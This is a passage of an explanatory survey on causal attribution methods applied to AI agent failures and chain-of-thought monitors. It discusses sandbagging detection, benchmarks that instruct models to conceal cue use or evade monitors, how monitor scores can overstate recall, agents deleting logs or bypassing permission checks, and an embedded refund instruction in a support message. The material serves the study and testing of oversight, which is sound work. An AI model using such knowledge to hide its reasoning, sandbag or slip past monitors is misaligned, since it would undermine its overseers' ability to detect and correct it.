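| Assumed graph | X, permissions | Y, deletions | Z, failed commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| X→Y→Z | 0.2 | 5.0 | −0.2 |
| Z→Y→X | −3.4 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

In the reversed chain, X is the most surprising variable given its cause. With so many deletions, permissions should have been about 2.6 above normal, but they were only 0.2 above. If the analyst instead asks why Z was high, the answer is Z's own noise, because Z has no cause in this graph. The squared surprises add up to 25.1 in both rows, so the hour was equally improbable under either graph. Logs showing whether the deletions came before or after the failed commands might help her choose between the two graphs.

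Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, simulated sales data and analysed it using a causal graph with some arrows reversed. Neither of the two methods they compared found the true cause, and the one based on the causal graph wrongly identified more variables as causes than simple business arithmetic did. The data could not reveal the error in the graph, because the graph had an arrow between every pair of variables. In another simulation, they left real arrows out of the graph. The results were wrong again, and a software test for incorrect graphs failed to reject the graph.

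*Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) notes that analysts seldom know the graph perfectly. If they have no graph, the method in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (2025) can still produce a shortlist of possible causes.

### Equations, noise and hidden causes

Janzing and colleagues assume that the causal graph also holds during the anomaly, so a graph that is correct for normal operation is not enough. An agent that finds a new way around a permission check may break this assumption, because permissions no longer limit what it deletes.

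The analyst also needs the equations. She usually fits them to ordinary data, which contain few or no values as extreme as the one she wants to explain. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) estimates the graph from data too, then uses it to explain why a prediction model made a large error. Any mistake in the estimated graph can then lead the analyst to the wrong cause.

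She must also be able to recover the noise. Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues note that the 2022 version of the outlier method, by Budhathoki and colleagues, requires equations she can invert, so that the observed values determine every noise term (*Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems*, 2024). This is easy in the chain because she only has to subtract.

With the noise in hand, she can also calculate a counterfactual. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give an example in which X is pure noise, Y is X plus noise, and Z is X plus Y plus noise. Suppose that X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. To find out what Z would have been had Y been 3, there are three steps:

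1. Abduction: work out the noise terms from what happened. They are 1, 1 and −1.
2. Action: replace the equation for Y with Y = 3.
3. Prediction: recalculate Z with the same noise. It is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

This assumes that something outside the model sets Y to 3. A "backtracking" counterfactual instead keeps the equations as they are and changes the noise to account for the new Y. If Y was 3 because X was 2, then Z would have been 4. So the question "what if the agents had deleted a normal number of files?" can have different answers depending on whether somebody blocked the extra deletions or the agents never had a reason to make them.

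Abduction is much harder when the system is a language model. Suppose an agent deletes a log in 60% of runs that reach a certain point. An analyst who sees the deletion learns only that the random draws were among the many that lead to it. If she knows how the draws affect the agent in both the actual and the counterfactual situation, she can calculate a probability for the counterfactual, but she can't get a definite answer by subtraction.

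Hidden common causes can also mislead an analyst who knows where they are in the graph. Suppose half of all runs use a new version of an agent, which always writes long explanations and deletes files in 60% of runs. The old version deletes files in 10% of runs and never writes long explanations. The writing itself has no effect on deletions. Then a prompt change makes both versions write at length. Among runs with long explanations, the deletion rate falls from 60% to 35%, because these runs now include the old version. An analyst who can't see the version might conclude that the agents now delete files less often, although only their writing changed.

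*Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that in cases like this more than one set of root causes can fit the data. A change in the writing alone fits, and so does a change in both the writing and the deletions. A set that fits will still fit if more mechanisms are added to it, because a mechanism that is allowed to change can stay the same. Sometimes the data rule out the smaller set, because a fault in the writing alone could not produce so large a shift. Rahman and colleagues look for these cases by training neural networks to reproduce both the normal and the abnormal data while keeping one mechanism fixed. If no model can do this, that mechanism must have changed. On two test applications made up of many small cloud services, their method ranked a true cause first in 88% and 78% of cases, while the best competing method did so in 75% and 71%.

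Such methods compare many abnormal observations with many normal ones. *PRIM* (2026) also proves that the root causes are identifiable if there are enough samples from each abnormal period and no hidden common causes. The proof doesn't apply when an investigator has only one anomaly, as with a single alert.

### When a mechanism has changed

In the chain, the equations stayed the same and one noise term was unusually large. An equation can also change, for instance when an update makes agents delete two files instead of one for each extra permission. Weilbach and colleagues model both kinds of fault and ask whether the failure would have occurred if one part of the system had behaved normally at one moment. They found more of the true causes by restoring both the normal equation and normal noise than by restoring only the noise.

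If the change lasts, the analyst can compare the periods before and after it, using a 2021 method by Budhathoki and colleagues that Zhou and colleagues describe. She estimates how each variable depends on its causes in each period. She then replaces the old relationships with the new ones, one at a time, and records how the target's average changes. Averaging each replacement's effect over all possible orders gives its Shapley value. This method could explain why a monitor's alert rate doubled in a month, but not why the monitor raised one particular alert.

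Zhou and colleagues object that some of those orders make no causal sense. Their "unified" method follows the order of the arrows and combines it with the arithmetic that businesses use to break down their figures. Suppose a shop that sold 100 units at $10 raises its price to $12. Under the old demand, it would have sold 80 units at the new price. But demand has grown by 10 units at any price, so it sells 90, and revenue rises by $80, from $1,000 to $1,080.

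| Method | Due to price | Due to units sold |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic that ignores the effect of price on sales | +$200 | −$120 |
| Shapley average | −$30 | +$110 |
| Unified method | −$40 | +$120 |

The simple arithmetic gives falling sales as the cause, although demand has improved and sales fell only because of the price. The other two methods give contributions with the right signs but different sizes. Zhou and colleagues count the difference as an error in the Shapley average, and in their simulations the unified method comes closest to the true contributions. But they define the true contribution as the one calculated in causal order, so this result partly follows from their definition.

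The unified method took 1.6 seconds on a laptop for a system with more than 130 business metrics, about 400 times faster than the older method in a comparable setup. It also needs less data. In one simulation, the older method found the right causes with 100 observations per period but not with 30, even with the correct graph. However, the unified method works only for quantities that the analyst can break down into sums, products or weighted averages, and the causal arrows the analyst adds must be correct. Outliers can also distort its results.

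### When "but for" fails

An alert is usually a yes-or-no event, and investigators want to know whether something caused it, rather than how many points of surprise that thing contributed. Lawyers often use the "but for" test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first.

The "but for" test fails when two sufficient causes are both present. In an earlier example, either an expired token or a full disk was enough to trigger an alert, and 10 runs in 1,000 had both faults. In those runs, removing either fault alone would not have prevented the alert, because the other would still have triggered it, so the test finds that neither fault caused the alert.

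Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a definition that handles such cases. It revises one that he and Pearl first published in 2001. Relative to a structural causal model and the noise values of this particular case, X = x is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and the event both happened.
- **AC2.** There is another value x′ for X, and a set W of other variables (which may be empty), such that the event would not have happened if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept the values they actually had.
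- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

X can be several variables at once. With the two faults, changing only the token doesn't stop the alert, whatever else the analyst holds at its actual value, but changing both the token and the disk does. The actual cause is therefore the expired token and the full disk together, and each fault is part of that cause.

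The set W matters when one cause preempts another. Suppose a monitor checks an agent's reasoning, and checks its commands only if the reasoning check finds nothing. The agent proposes deleting a log and then deletes it, as it would have done even without the proposal. The reasoning check fires, so the command check never runs. Without the proposal, the command check would have fired instead, so the proposal fails the "but for" test. But the analyst can put "the command check did not fire" into W, because that is what actually happened. With that held fixed, removing the proposal stops the alert, which means the proposal caused the alert and the deletion did not.

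This answer depends on what the model contains. If the analyst records only the proposal, the deletion and the alert, without the two checks, the case looks just like that of the two faults, and the proposal and the deletion each become part of the cause. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition of actual cause correct, and aims only to show that his is useful.

The definition can also count too many things as causes. In the chain of permissions, deletions and failed commands, the monitor raises an alert when Z reaches 4. Had X been −1 instead of 0.2, Z would have been 3.8 and there would have been no alert. So X = 0.2 meets all three conditions, although the number of permissions was almost perfectly normal. Halpern (2008) had already argued in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that structural equations alone aren't enough to determine what caused what.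 He adds a ranking of how normal different situations are, and a change counts only if it leads to a situation at least as normal as the real one. If values nearer the average are more normal, moving X to −1 doesn't count but moving Y to 0.2 does. The deletions therefore remain a cause and the permissions no longer are, which agrees with the outlier scores.

### Explaining a process monitor's predictions

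*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) applies Halpern's definition to a different type of monitor. A process monitor is a classifier that reads a sequence of events, such as the steps in a hospital patient's treatment, and predicts how the case will end. The paper explains why the classifier made its prediction rather than why the case ended as it did.

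One method uses a causal graph in which each event can depend on all earlier events, and the prediction depends on the events. It ranks events by "degree of responsibility", which is 1/(c + w). Here c is the number of variables in the smallest cause containing the event, and w is the number of other variables that must be held at their actual values for a change in that cause to change the prediction. An expired token that triggers an alert by itself has a responsibility of 1. If a full disk would also have triggered the alert by itself, each fault has a responsibility of 1/2.

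To apply the definition exactly, they would need the equations of the hospital or business that produced the events. They use a simulator instead, a neural network trained on past cases to generate plausible sequences. Their tool, AC4PM, works as follows:

1. Generate 100 sequences similar to the one in question and add them to the past cases.
2. Find the sequences for which the classifier makes a different prediction.
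3. For each one, find the shortest opening stretch that guarantees this different prediction in every available sequence that starts the same way.
4. Treat the original events that changed within that stretch as a candidate cause.
5. Discard the candidate if changing only some of those events also changes the prediction in another sequence.
6. Give each event in the remaining candidates a score, which is higher when the candidate contains fewer events.

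The simulator generates similar cases, but it can't rerun the same case with one event changed, because it doesn't have the original noise values. Yaacov and colleagues prove that if the tool had every possible sequence, its answers would meet AC1 and AC2 but might not meet AC3, so they could include unnecessary events. When the tool has only a sample of sequences, its scores are estimates.

The tool also always leaves W empty, because holding a later event fixed could produce a sequence that never occurs in reality. Yaacov and colleagues acknowledge that this can overstate responsibility. Identifying the cause in the monitor with two checks depended on holding something fixed. With W empty, the analyst has to remove both the proposal and the deletion to stop the alert, so she would list both as causes even if her model included the two checks.

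Yaacov and colleagues compared AC4PM with LIME and SHAP, two common tools that score how much each input contributed to a classifier's output. They used 22 datasets of up to about 130,000 sequences each, explaining 10 correct predictions per dataset and repeating each explanation 10 times. With a neural network as the classifier, AC4PM's explanations were more consistent between repeats than LIME's on 17 datasets and shorter on 21. With a classifier built from decision trees, AC4PM's explanations were more consistent than LIME's on only 11 datasets and shorter on 19. SHAP ran out of memory on about half of the datasets.

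Explanations can be short and consistent but still wrong. For example, a tool could name the same irrelevant event every time. Yaacov and colleagues did not compare their explanations with known causes, and they list that comparison as future work.

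## If a cue changes behaviour on average, did it cause this particular case?

An investigator who does not know an agent's equations can still run an experiment. She gives the agent many tasks and adds a cue to the prompt in a random half of the runs. A cue is anything in the input that might influence the agent, such as the note about old logs. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 80% of runs with the cue and 50% of runs without it, with enough runs that she can ignore sampling error. The cue makes misbehaviour more common. But she wanted to explain one particular run in which the cue was present and the agent misbehaved, and it might have misbehaved in that run without the cue.

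Courts have the same problem. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a lawsuit by more than 3,000 women who claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and also that it caused theirs. The court would consider a general effect only at the highest dose. It examined two women's cases closely and found no proof that the drug had caused diabetes in either. Dawid and Musio point out that in such a case we know the woman took the drug and developed diabetes, and are uncertain only about whether one caused the other.

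### Four types of run

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the name "probability of necessity" to the kind of counterfactual probability that came up with the deleted log. For a cue X and misbehaviour Y, it is the chance that the agent would have behaved well without the cue, given that the cue was present and the agent misbehaved:

```
PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)
```

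Each run belongs to one of four types, depending on Y(0) and Y(1), its outcomes without and with the cue. The investigator never observes a run's type, because she sees each run only with the cue or only without it. She does know that 80% of runs would misbehave with the cue and 50% would misbehave without it. The shares of the four types then depend on one unknown, b, the share of runs in which the cue prevents misbehaviour.

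| What the agent would do | Share of runs | If b = 0 | If b = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehave only with the cue | 30% + b | 30% | 50% |
| Misbehave either way | 50% − b | 50% | 30% |
| Misbehave only without the cue | b | 0% | 20% |
| Behave well either way | 20% − b | 20% | 0% |

No share can be negative, so b is at most 20%. The cue is necessary only in runs that would misbehave with it and not without it. These make up between 30% and 50% of all runs, and dividing by the 80% that misbehave with the cue gives a PN between 37.5% and 62.5%. In general, if p1 and p0 are the rates with and without the cue and p1 is the larger:

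```
(p1 − p0) / p1  ≤  PN  ≤  min(p1, 1 − p0) / p1
```

Tian and Pearl show that these bounds are the tightest possible without further assumptions or other kinds of data, so a larger experiment of the same kind would not narrow them. The range shrinks to a single value in two cases. If the agent never misbehaves without the cue, PN is 100%. If it always misbehaves with the cue, the cue can't have prevented misbehaviour, and PN equals p1 − p0.

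Courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl note that a doubled risk guarantees a PN of at least 50% if nothing confounds the comparison. PN can also exceed 50% when the increase is smaller. Here the cue multiplies the risk by only 1.6, and PN could still be 62.5%.

### Could the cue also prevent misbehaviour?

If the cue never prevents misbehaviour, b is 0 and PN is exactly 37.5%. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". The experiment doesn't determine b, so the justification has to come from knowledge of how the cue works. If the cue is a password to a server that the agent couldn't otherwise damage, it is hard to see how the cue could prevent the damage. The assumption is less clear for a note saying that old logs can be deleted, because the note could also prompt the agent to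 check more carefully before deleting one. A model might also recognise a planted cue as a test and behave better because of it.

I think random sampling is another reason for doubt with language models. Adding a cue changes the probabilities of all the words that follow, so the same random draws can produce quite different text, and some runs would go better with the cue purely by luck. If this made the outcomes with and without the cue completely unrelated, half of the misbehaving runs would have gone well without the cue, and PN would be 50%.

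Data can sometimes show that monotonicity is false. Tian and Pearl's test compares the experiment with ordinary logs, where only some runs contain the cue. If monotonicity holds, the overall misbehaviour rate in the logs must lie between 50% and 80%. If the rate is 85%, either the cue sometimes prevents misbehaviour or the logs and the experiment cover different kinds of runs. A rate inside the range doesn't prove monotonicity.

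Results for separate groups of tasks can also refute the assumption that the cue never prevents misbehaviour. Suppose half the tasks are coding tasks, where the cue raises the misbehaviour rate from 30% to 100%, and half are writing tasks, where it lowers the rate from 70% to 60%. The average rates are still 50% without the cue and 80% with it. But the cue must have prevented misbehaviour in at least 10% of the writing runs, so the figure of 37.5% is wrong. The group rates put PN between 43.75% and 62.5%.

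### More evidence about the case

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki and Cai, 2012) shows that splitting the runs into groups can narrow the range even when the data don't rule out monotonicity. Suppose the cue raises the rate from 10% to 60% on easy tasks and from 90% to 100% on hard ones, and the two are equally common. The averages are 50% and 80% again, but PN over all tasks is now between 37.5% and 43.75%. The group matters even more for a single run, because the probability that the cue was necessary is exactly 10% on a hard task and at least 83% on an easy one.

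Ordinary logs can add information that an experiment lacks. In an invented example by Tian and Pearl, researchers assign patients either to take a drug or to go without it. Of every 1,000 patients, 16 die with the drug and 14 die without it. From this experiment alone, the probability that a patient who took the drug and died would have survived without it (PN) could be anywhere from 12.5% to 100%. Outside the experiment, 2 of 1,000 patients who choose the drug die, as do 28 of 1,000 who avoid it. The experiment implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The patients who avoided it already account for all 28, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug must have caused both deaths among its users. An investigator could similarly compare an experiment on a cue with logs in which an agent chose for itself whether to open the file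 containing it.

A transcript may also add little evidence that the note caused the deletion, even if it shows the agent opening the file, quoting the note, proposing to delete the log and then deleting it. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) illustrates this with an imagined medicine that raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. For a healthy child who took it, PN is between 50% and 100%. Even if researchers could observe unlimited intermediate steps, all turning out as the theory predicts, a chain of similar steps might only narrow the range to between 58% and 100%. A missing step can still rule out a cause, as a missing path in a complete log can.

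### Scoring a monitor that names the cue

Researchers also use cue experiments to test monitors. They give the monitor a model's chain of thought and ask whether the cue influenced the outcome. OpenAI researchers introduced a widely used version of this test in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released much of its data and code. For each problem, the test works as follows:

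1. Run the model several times with the cue (X = 1) and several times without it (X = 0).
2. Record whether the target outcome occurs (Y), for example whether the model gives the answer that a hint suggested.
3. Record whether the monitor attributes the outcome to the cue (Z).
4. Calculate R = (p1 − p0) / p1.
5. Take the share of runs with both the cue and the outcome that the monitor flags, divide it by R, and cap the result at 1.

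R is the lower bound on PN. In the 80% and 50% example, the cue caused at least 37.5% of the misbehaviour that occurred with it, so a monitor must flag at least 37.5% of those runs to get the full score of 1. A monitor that flags 30% of them scores 0.8. Any score below 1 means the monitor missed some runs in which the cue was necessary, but a monitor that scores 1 may have missed some too, because the score doesn't depend on which runs it flags.

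The full OpenAI score multiplies this sensitivity by the geometric mean of two specificities. One is the share of runs the monitor correctly leaves unflagged when the cue is present but the outcome does not occur, and the other is the share it leaves unflagged when there is no cue. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post on the choice of score, explains that the score is meant to separate how monitorable an agent is from how often it misbehaves. The more common F1 score depends on both. A monitor that catches 90% of bad runs and clears 90% of good ones has an F1 of 0.90 if half of all runs are bad, but only 0.15 if 1% are.

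Sampling error can make the test seriously misleading. Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with the cue and 30 times without. They originally kept every problem on which the outcome was more common with the cue. But a cue with no effect will still appear to have a positive one about half the time, and the monitor then loses points for failing to find an influence that didn't exist.

This happened in a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The score fell late in a reinforcement learning run, as it would if the model had learned to hide its sandbagging. But when Guan and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that many of the wrong answers were on problems where the cue had little effect, and often differed from the wrong answer the cue suggested. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging and was making ordinary mistakes.

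They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a cue has a clear effect on a problem and the other 40% to calculate the score. Using the same runs for both would favour problems where chance had exaggerated the effect. They also report no result if fewer than 10% of problems qualify. The apparent fall then disappears because too few problems qualify from about training step 600 onwards.

### MonitorBench

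MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark, applies the same minimum criterion to a wider range of tasks. It also has two stress tests. One tells the model not to mention the factors behind its answer, and the other tells it to evade a monitor that looks for them. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators found lower monitorability in more capable models.

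Wang and colleagues used eight tasks adapted from MonitorBench to study looped models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. OpenAI had reported that its GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than earlier models, and some people had speculated that a looped design was why. The researchers instructed a small looped model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, to conceal its use of the cue and increased the number of loops from four to eight. Its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% in science and from 54.4% to 43.6% in engineering. Scores on the other five tasks changed much less. Looped models were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

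The score has no specificity term, so a monitor that flagged every run would get 100%. They ran each problem only four times per condition, so R is very imprecise for any one problem. However, they required the cue to have a positive effect at every loop depth they compared, which should remove many purely accidental effects. Some transcripts suggest that with more loops, the model solves the problem itself and uses the suggested answer as a check. In that case, the lower score could partly reflect a change in how the model uses the cue, as well as more successful concealment.

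### How many caused cases does the monitor catch?

Fu and colleagues define a monitor's causal recall as the share of cue-caused outcomes that it flags:

```
causal recall = P(Z(1) = 1 | Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0)
```

Here Z(1) is the monitor's verdict when the cue is present. Nobody can observe causal recall directly, since that would require knowing which outcomes the cue caused, but Fu and colleagues prove bounds on it. If s is the share of runs with both the cue and the outcome that the monitor flags, and p1 is greater than p0, then:

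```
max(0, (s + R − 1) / R)  ≤  causal recall  ≤  min(1, s / R)
```

For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 runs with the cue show misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 560 of those (70%). The cue caused at least 300 of the 800. If it caused exactly 300, the monitor may have flagged all of them, for a causal recall of 100%. But all 240 unflagged runs could also be among those 300, in which case the monitor caught only 60, for a recall of 20%. If the cue caused more than 300, the lowest possible recall is higher, so recall still falls between 20% and 100%.

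The upper bound is the same as the OpenAI sensitivity score. That score therefore equals the monitor's recall only if as many of its flags as possible fall on runs in which the cue was necessary. In this example the monitor has a perfect sensitivity score but may have missed four fifths of the cases that the cue caused. To guarantee 90% recall, it would have to flag 96% of the misbehaving runs. The two bounds are equal if the outcome never occurs without the cue, because the cue then caused every outcome that occurred with it. Fu and colleagues say that they derived their bounds independently and that OpenAI researchers published equivalent ones in October 2026.

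The theorem doesn't assume monotonicity, but it does assume that only the cue differs between the two conditions. The model, its sampling settings, the outcome labelling procedure and the monitor must all stay the same, and each run must start afresh. If an agent remembers earlier runs, or engineers update the monitor halfway through, the bounds may fail. The bounds also describe true long-run rates, so estimates from a few runs have sampling error in addition to the width of the range.

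Fu and colleagues then used three training methods on each of three models to make them explain the role of cues more openly in their reasoning. They tested each resulting model with three monitors on 12 MonitorBench tasks, with eight runs per condition. To score the results, they multiplied each bound by the monitor's specificity in runs with the cue. The upper-bound score rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and the lower-bound score rose in 26.

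The largest gain came from training Mistral Small 3.2-24B with reinforcement learning. With one monitor, its range for the product of causal recall and specificity moved from 36.6–45.8 to 61.6–76.3 on a 100-point scale. The ranges don't overlap, so the product improved, apart from sampling error. Some other results are less clear. On one set of logic problems, training raised the upper score of Qwen3.5-4B by 12.5 points and lowered its lower score by 6.2. The usual sensitivity-based score alone would have shown an improvement.

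### When the monitor names the cue

The reinforcement learning method gives the highest reward when the target outcome occurs and the reasoning attributes it to the cue, whether or not the outcome would have occurred without the cue. A model could therefore learn to credit the cue even when it made no difference.

In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, an app's maker advertises it as protecting privacy, although it collects users' data. The prompt includes a warning that downloads may fall unless the model promotes the app's privacy. The original model wrote that it rejected this pressure, then promoted privacy anyway. After training, the model wrote that it was promoting privacy because of the pressure. Each of the three monitors flagged the trained model's reasoning four times out of four, and the original model's at most once out of four. But the model might well choose privacy as the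 selling point of such an app without any pressure, and we can't tell whether it would from its reasoning in runs with the pressure.

A monitor can also be right that a model used a cue when the cue wasn't necessary. Fu and colleagues imagine a model that follows a correct hint in 80% of runs and would find the answer by itself in 25%, independently of whether it follows the hint. It answers correctly 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. Suppose a monitor flags exactly the runs in which the model follows the hint. In a quarter of those runs, the model would have answered correctly anyway. (Halpern's definition of an actual cause can still count the hint as part of the cause in such runs, because it allows for several sufficient causes.)

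An investigator with a flagged run needs to know how often the monitor is right when it attributes misbehaviour to the cue. Causal recall doesn't measure this, and neither do the specificity terms, which cover only runs without the cue or without the outcome. A monitor that flagged every misbehaving run with the cue, and no other runs, would get a perfect score and 100% causal recall. Yet in the 80% and 50% example, between 37.5% and 62.5% of its flags would be wrong, because the agent would have misbehaved without the cue. For the monitor that flags 560 of the 800 misbehaving runs, the cue could have been necessary in anywhere from 60 to 500 of the flagged runs. So when this monitor flags a run, the probability that the agent would have behaved well without the cue could be anywhere from 11% to 89%.

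## Can replaying an agent's run show which step caused a failure?

The cue experiments compared whole runs, so they could show that something in the prompt mattered but not where in a run things went wrong. To find that point, an investigator can replay the run by restoring the agent and its environment to an earlier state, continuing from there with or without an edit, and checking whether the run still fails. Most published methods deal with ordinary failures such as wrong answers, but the same procedure would apply to an agent that deletes a log.

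### The decisive step

Researchers often look for a failed run's decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. This definition comes from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of language-model agents, in which annotators marked one such step per run. Language models asked to find this step by reading the transcript did badly at first. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports a best accuracy of about 14%, and *AgenTracer* (2025) puts reasoning models generally below 10%. *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 with a more elaborate way of reasoning over the transcript, and reached 52% on the benchmark's automatically generated logs and 28% on its hand-crafted ones. Current models may do better.

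A run may have no decisive step. If two errors are each enough to cause the failure, correcting only one does not prevent it, just as fixing only the expired token or only the full disk did not stop the alert. Which step counts as decisive also depends on how much a correction may contain. Writing out the complete solution at the first step could rescue almost any run, which would make that step decisive.

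A model that reads a transcript is also only predicting the result of a rerun that nobody has done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give the example of AgentLocate, a 2026 method that defines the decisive step by a counterfactual but infers the outcome of that counterfactual from the log alone.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) gets its labels from experiments instead. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, then inserts an error. This method has produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks. Because the original run succeeded, there is good reason to blame the inserted error, although a random continuation could also fail by chance. *AgenTracer* inserts errors too, but it regenerates the whole run, so the steps before the error may also change. An agent's own mistakes may develop more gradually than inserted errors and be harder to pin to one step.

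### Resampling one decision

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, carries out the reruns. It treats a run as a series of states, actions and tool results, followed by an outcome score between 0 and 1. At each step the agent draws its action at random from the probabilities its model assigns in that state. An analyst can intervene in five ways:

- draw the action again from the same model
- force a particular action
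- replace a tool's result
- edit the history that the agent sees
- switch to a different model from that step onwards

The agent then remakes every later decision. Since one rerun could end well by luck, the tool repeats each intervention many times and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval.

To find the cause of a failure, the tool keeps everything before a step as it was, redraws that step from the same model, and lets the run continue. It does this for each step in turn. Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with an embedded instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. Suppose the agent decides on a refund 40% of the time and always carries out its decision. Reruns would then give these results:

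| Step redrawn | Reruns with a refund | Change from the actual run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% | −60 points |
| Decide on the refund | 40% | −60 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order did not cause the refund, but redrawing that step seems to prevent as many refunds as redrawing the decision, because the agent also repeats every later step, including the decision. Shah therefore uses a "point-of-commitment" rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this run, the rule selects the decision.

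The point of commitment is the last step at which resampling the agent's output could have prevented the failure. It can differ from the decisive step, which is the earliest step at which correcting the output could have prevented it. Suppose the agent had written down the embedded instruction as company policy while looking up the order. Correcting that note might have prevented the refund, which would make the lookup the decisive step, but the decision to issue the refund would still be the point of commitment.

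The step that the rule selects can also depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of backing out just before it issues the refund. In 20 reruns from that step, it will back out about once, which is too few times for the interval to exclude zero, so the rule selects the decision. In 1,000 reruns, it will back out about 50 times, and the rule will select the refund step instead, even though the agent hasn't changed.

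Resampling can miss a cause completely if the cause is reliable. If the embedded instruction worked every time, every rerun would end in a refund whichever step the analyst resampled, and no step would show an effect. She would have to edit the instruction out of the message to discover that it caused the refund.

Some runs fail only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the earlier step means repeating the later one too, so the failure rate drops 91 points, from 100% to 9%. Redrawing only the later step lowers it 70 points, to 30%. These effects add up to 161 points, more than the 91 there are to explain. Shah's tool can divide the 91 points using the Shapley value, by holding different sets of steps at their actual actions and redrawing the rest. The exact answer is 45.5 points for each step. On a synthetic model with this structure,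 the tool estimated 44 and 45, and roughly zero for an irrelevant third step.

Shah validated the tool only on synthetic models like this one, with planted causes. Those tests show that the calculations can recover a known cause, but real agents have longer histories and less predictable tools. The demonstrations also used mock tools, because repeating a real refund hundreds of times would be expensive.

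Resampling is simpler for a chain of thought because, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp note, there is no environment to restore. *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 paper by Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, resamples sentences of a model's reasoning to find which ones matter. An analyst can cut the text off just before the sentence that proposes deleting a log, let the model continue many times, and count the deletions. But if the model proposes the same deletion in different words, that rerun does not show what would have happened without the proposal.

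### Repairing a step

An analyst can also replace a step with a better one instead of redrawing it. In *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes three corrected versions of each step in a failed run. A step gets a "Causal Responsibility Score" of 1 if at least one version turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. Across four benchmarks, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (43%). In most of the repaired runs, only one or two steps scored 1.

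Despite its name, the score measures whether replacing a step can rescue the run. Suppose an agent misreads a price in step 2 and then, in step 5, correctly adds up the bill using the wrong price. Replacing step 5 with a version that uses the right price would rescue the run, so step 5 would score 1, although the agent's only mistake was in step 2. A step that did cause the failure can score 0 if the language model fails to write a good enough correction or the run lacks necessary information.

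More attempts can raise a step's score but never lower it. If reruns have a 20% chance of succeeding by luck, an irrelevant step has a 49% chance of scoring 1 after three attempts. Halpern's definition of an actual cause is similarly permissive, so he added a ranking of normality. CausalFlow instead asks the language model for small corrections and, when several succeed, chooses the smallest. But a small correction can still be far-fetched, for example if it changes one number to the right answer for no reason.

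CausalFlow's repair prompt includes the correct answer, along with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered its score by 21 percentage points on a benchmark of difficult web searches but made almost no difference in arithmetic. On the coding benchmark, CausalFlow checks repairs by running the repaired code. On the web-search and medical-browsing benchmarks, a language model predicts whether the repaired run would have succeeded. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs from each of these two benchmarks by hand and found a precision of 91% for web search and 86% for medical browsing.

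An engineer who only wants the agent to finish its task may not care whether a repair fixes the original mistake, but an investigator who wants to know the cause needs controls as well as a successful repair. *DoVer* (2025) treats the suspected cause as a hypothesis. It uses the log of a multi-agent run to guess which step went wrong, edits a plan or message there, and resumes from a checkpoint. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tests a suspected step by replaying the run with a repair, then uses a successful repair to refine the diagnosis.

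REFLECT includes a placebo control, which makes an edit that should not fix anything, and a wrong-step control, which makes the edit somewhere other than the suspected step. If runs recover just as often with either control, the repair's success is not evidence that the suspected step caused the failure. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Lin and colleagues ran the repairs at temperature 0 and the controls at 0.2. Temperature sets how much randomness a model uses in choosing words, so the repaired and control runs differ slightly in randomness as well as in the edit.

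### Errors that lead to other errors

A failed run often contains several errors, some of which lead to others. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, build graphs that connect categories of error, such as formatting errors or poor information retrieval. One of their datasets is TRAIL, a collection of 148 annotated runs, for which they build the graph as follows:

1. Draw an arrow from error A to error B if A usually comes first when both occur and B is more common in runs with A. This produces 27 arrows.
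2. Remove arrows that add too little to the graph's statistical fit, which leaves 13.
3. For each remaining arrow, take runs where A came before B. Have a language model rewrite the step containing A to remove that error, then continue the run with every tool output kept as it was.
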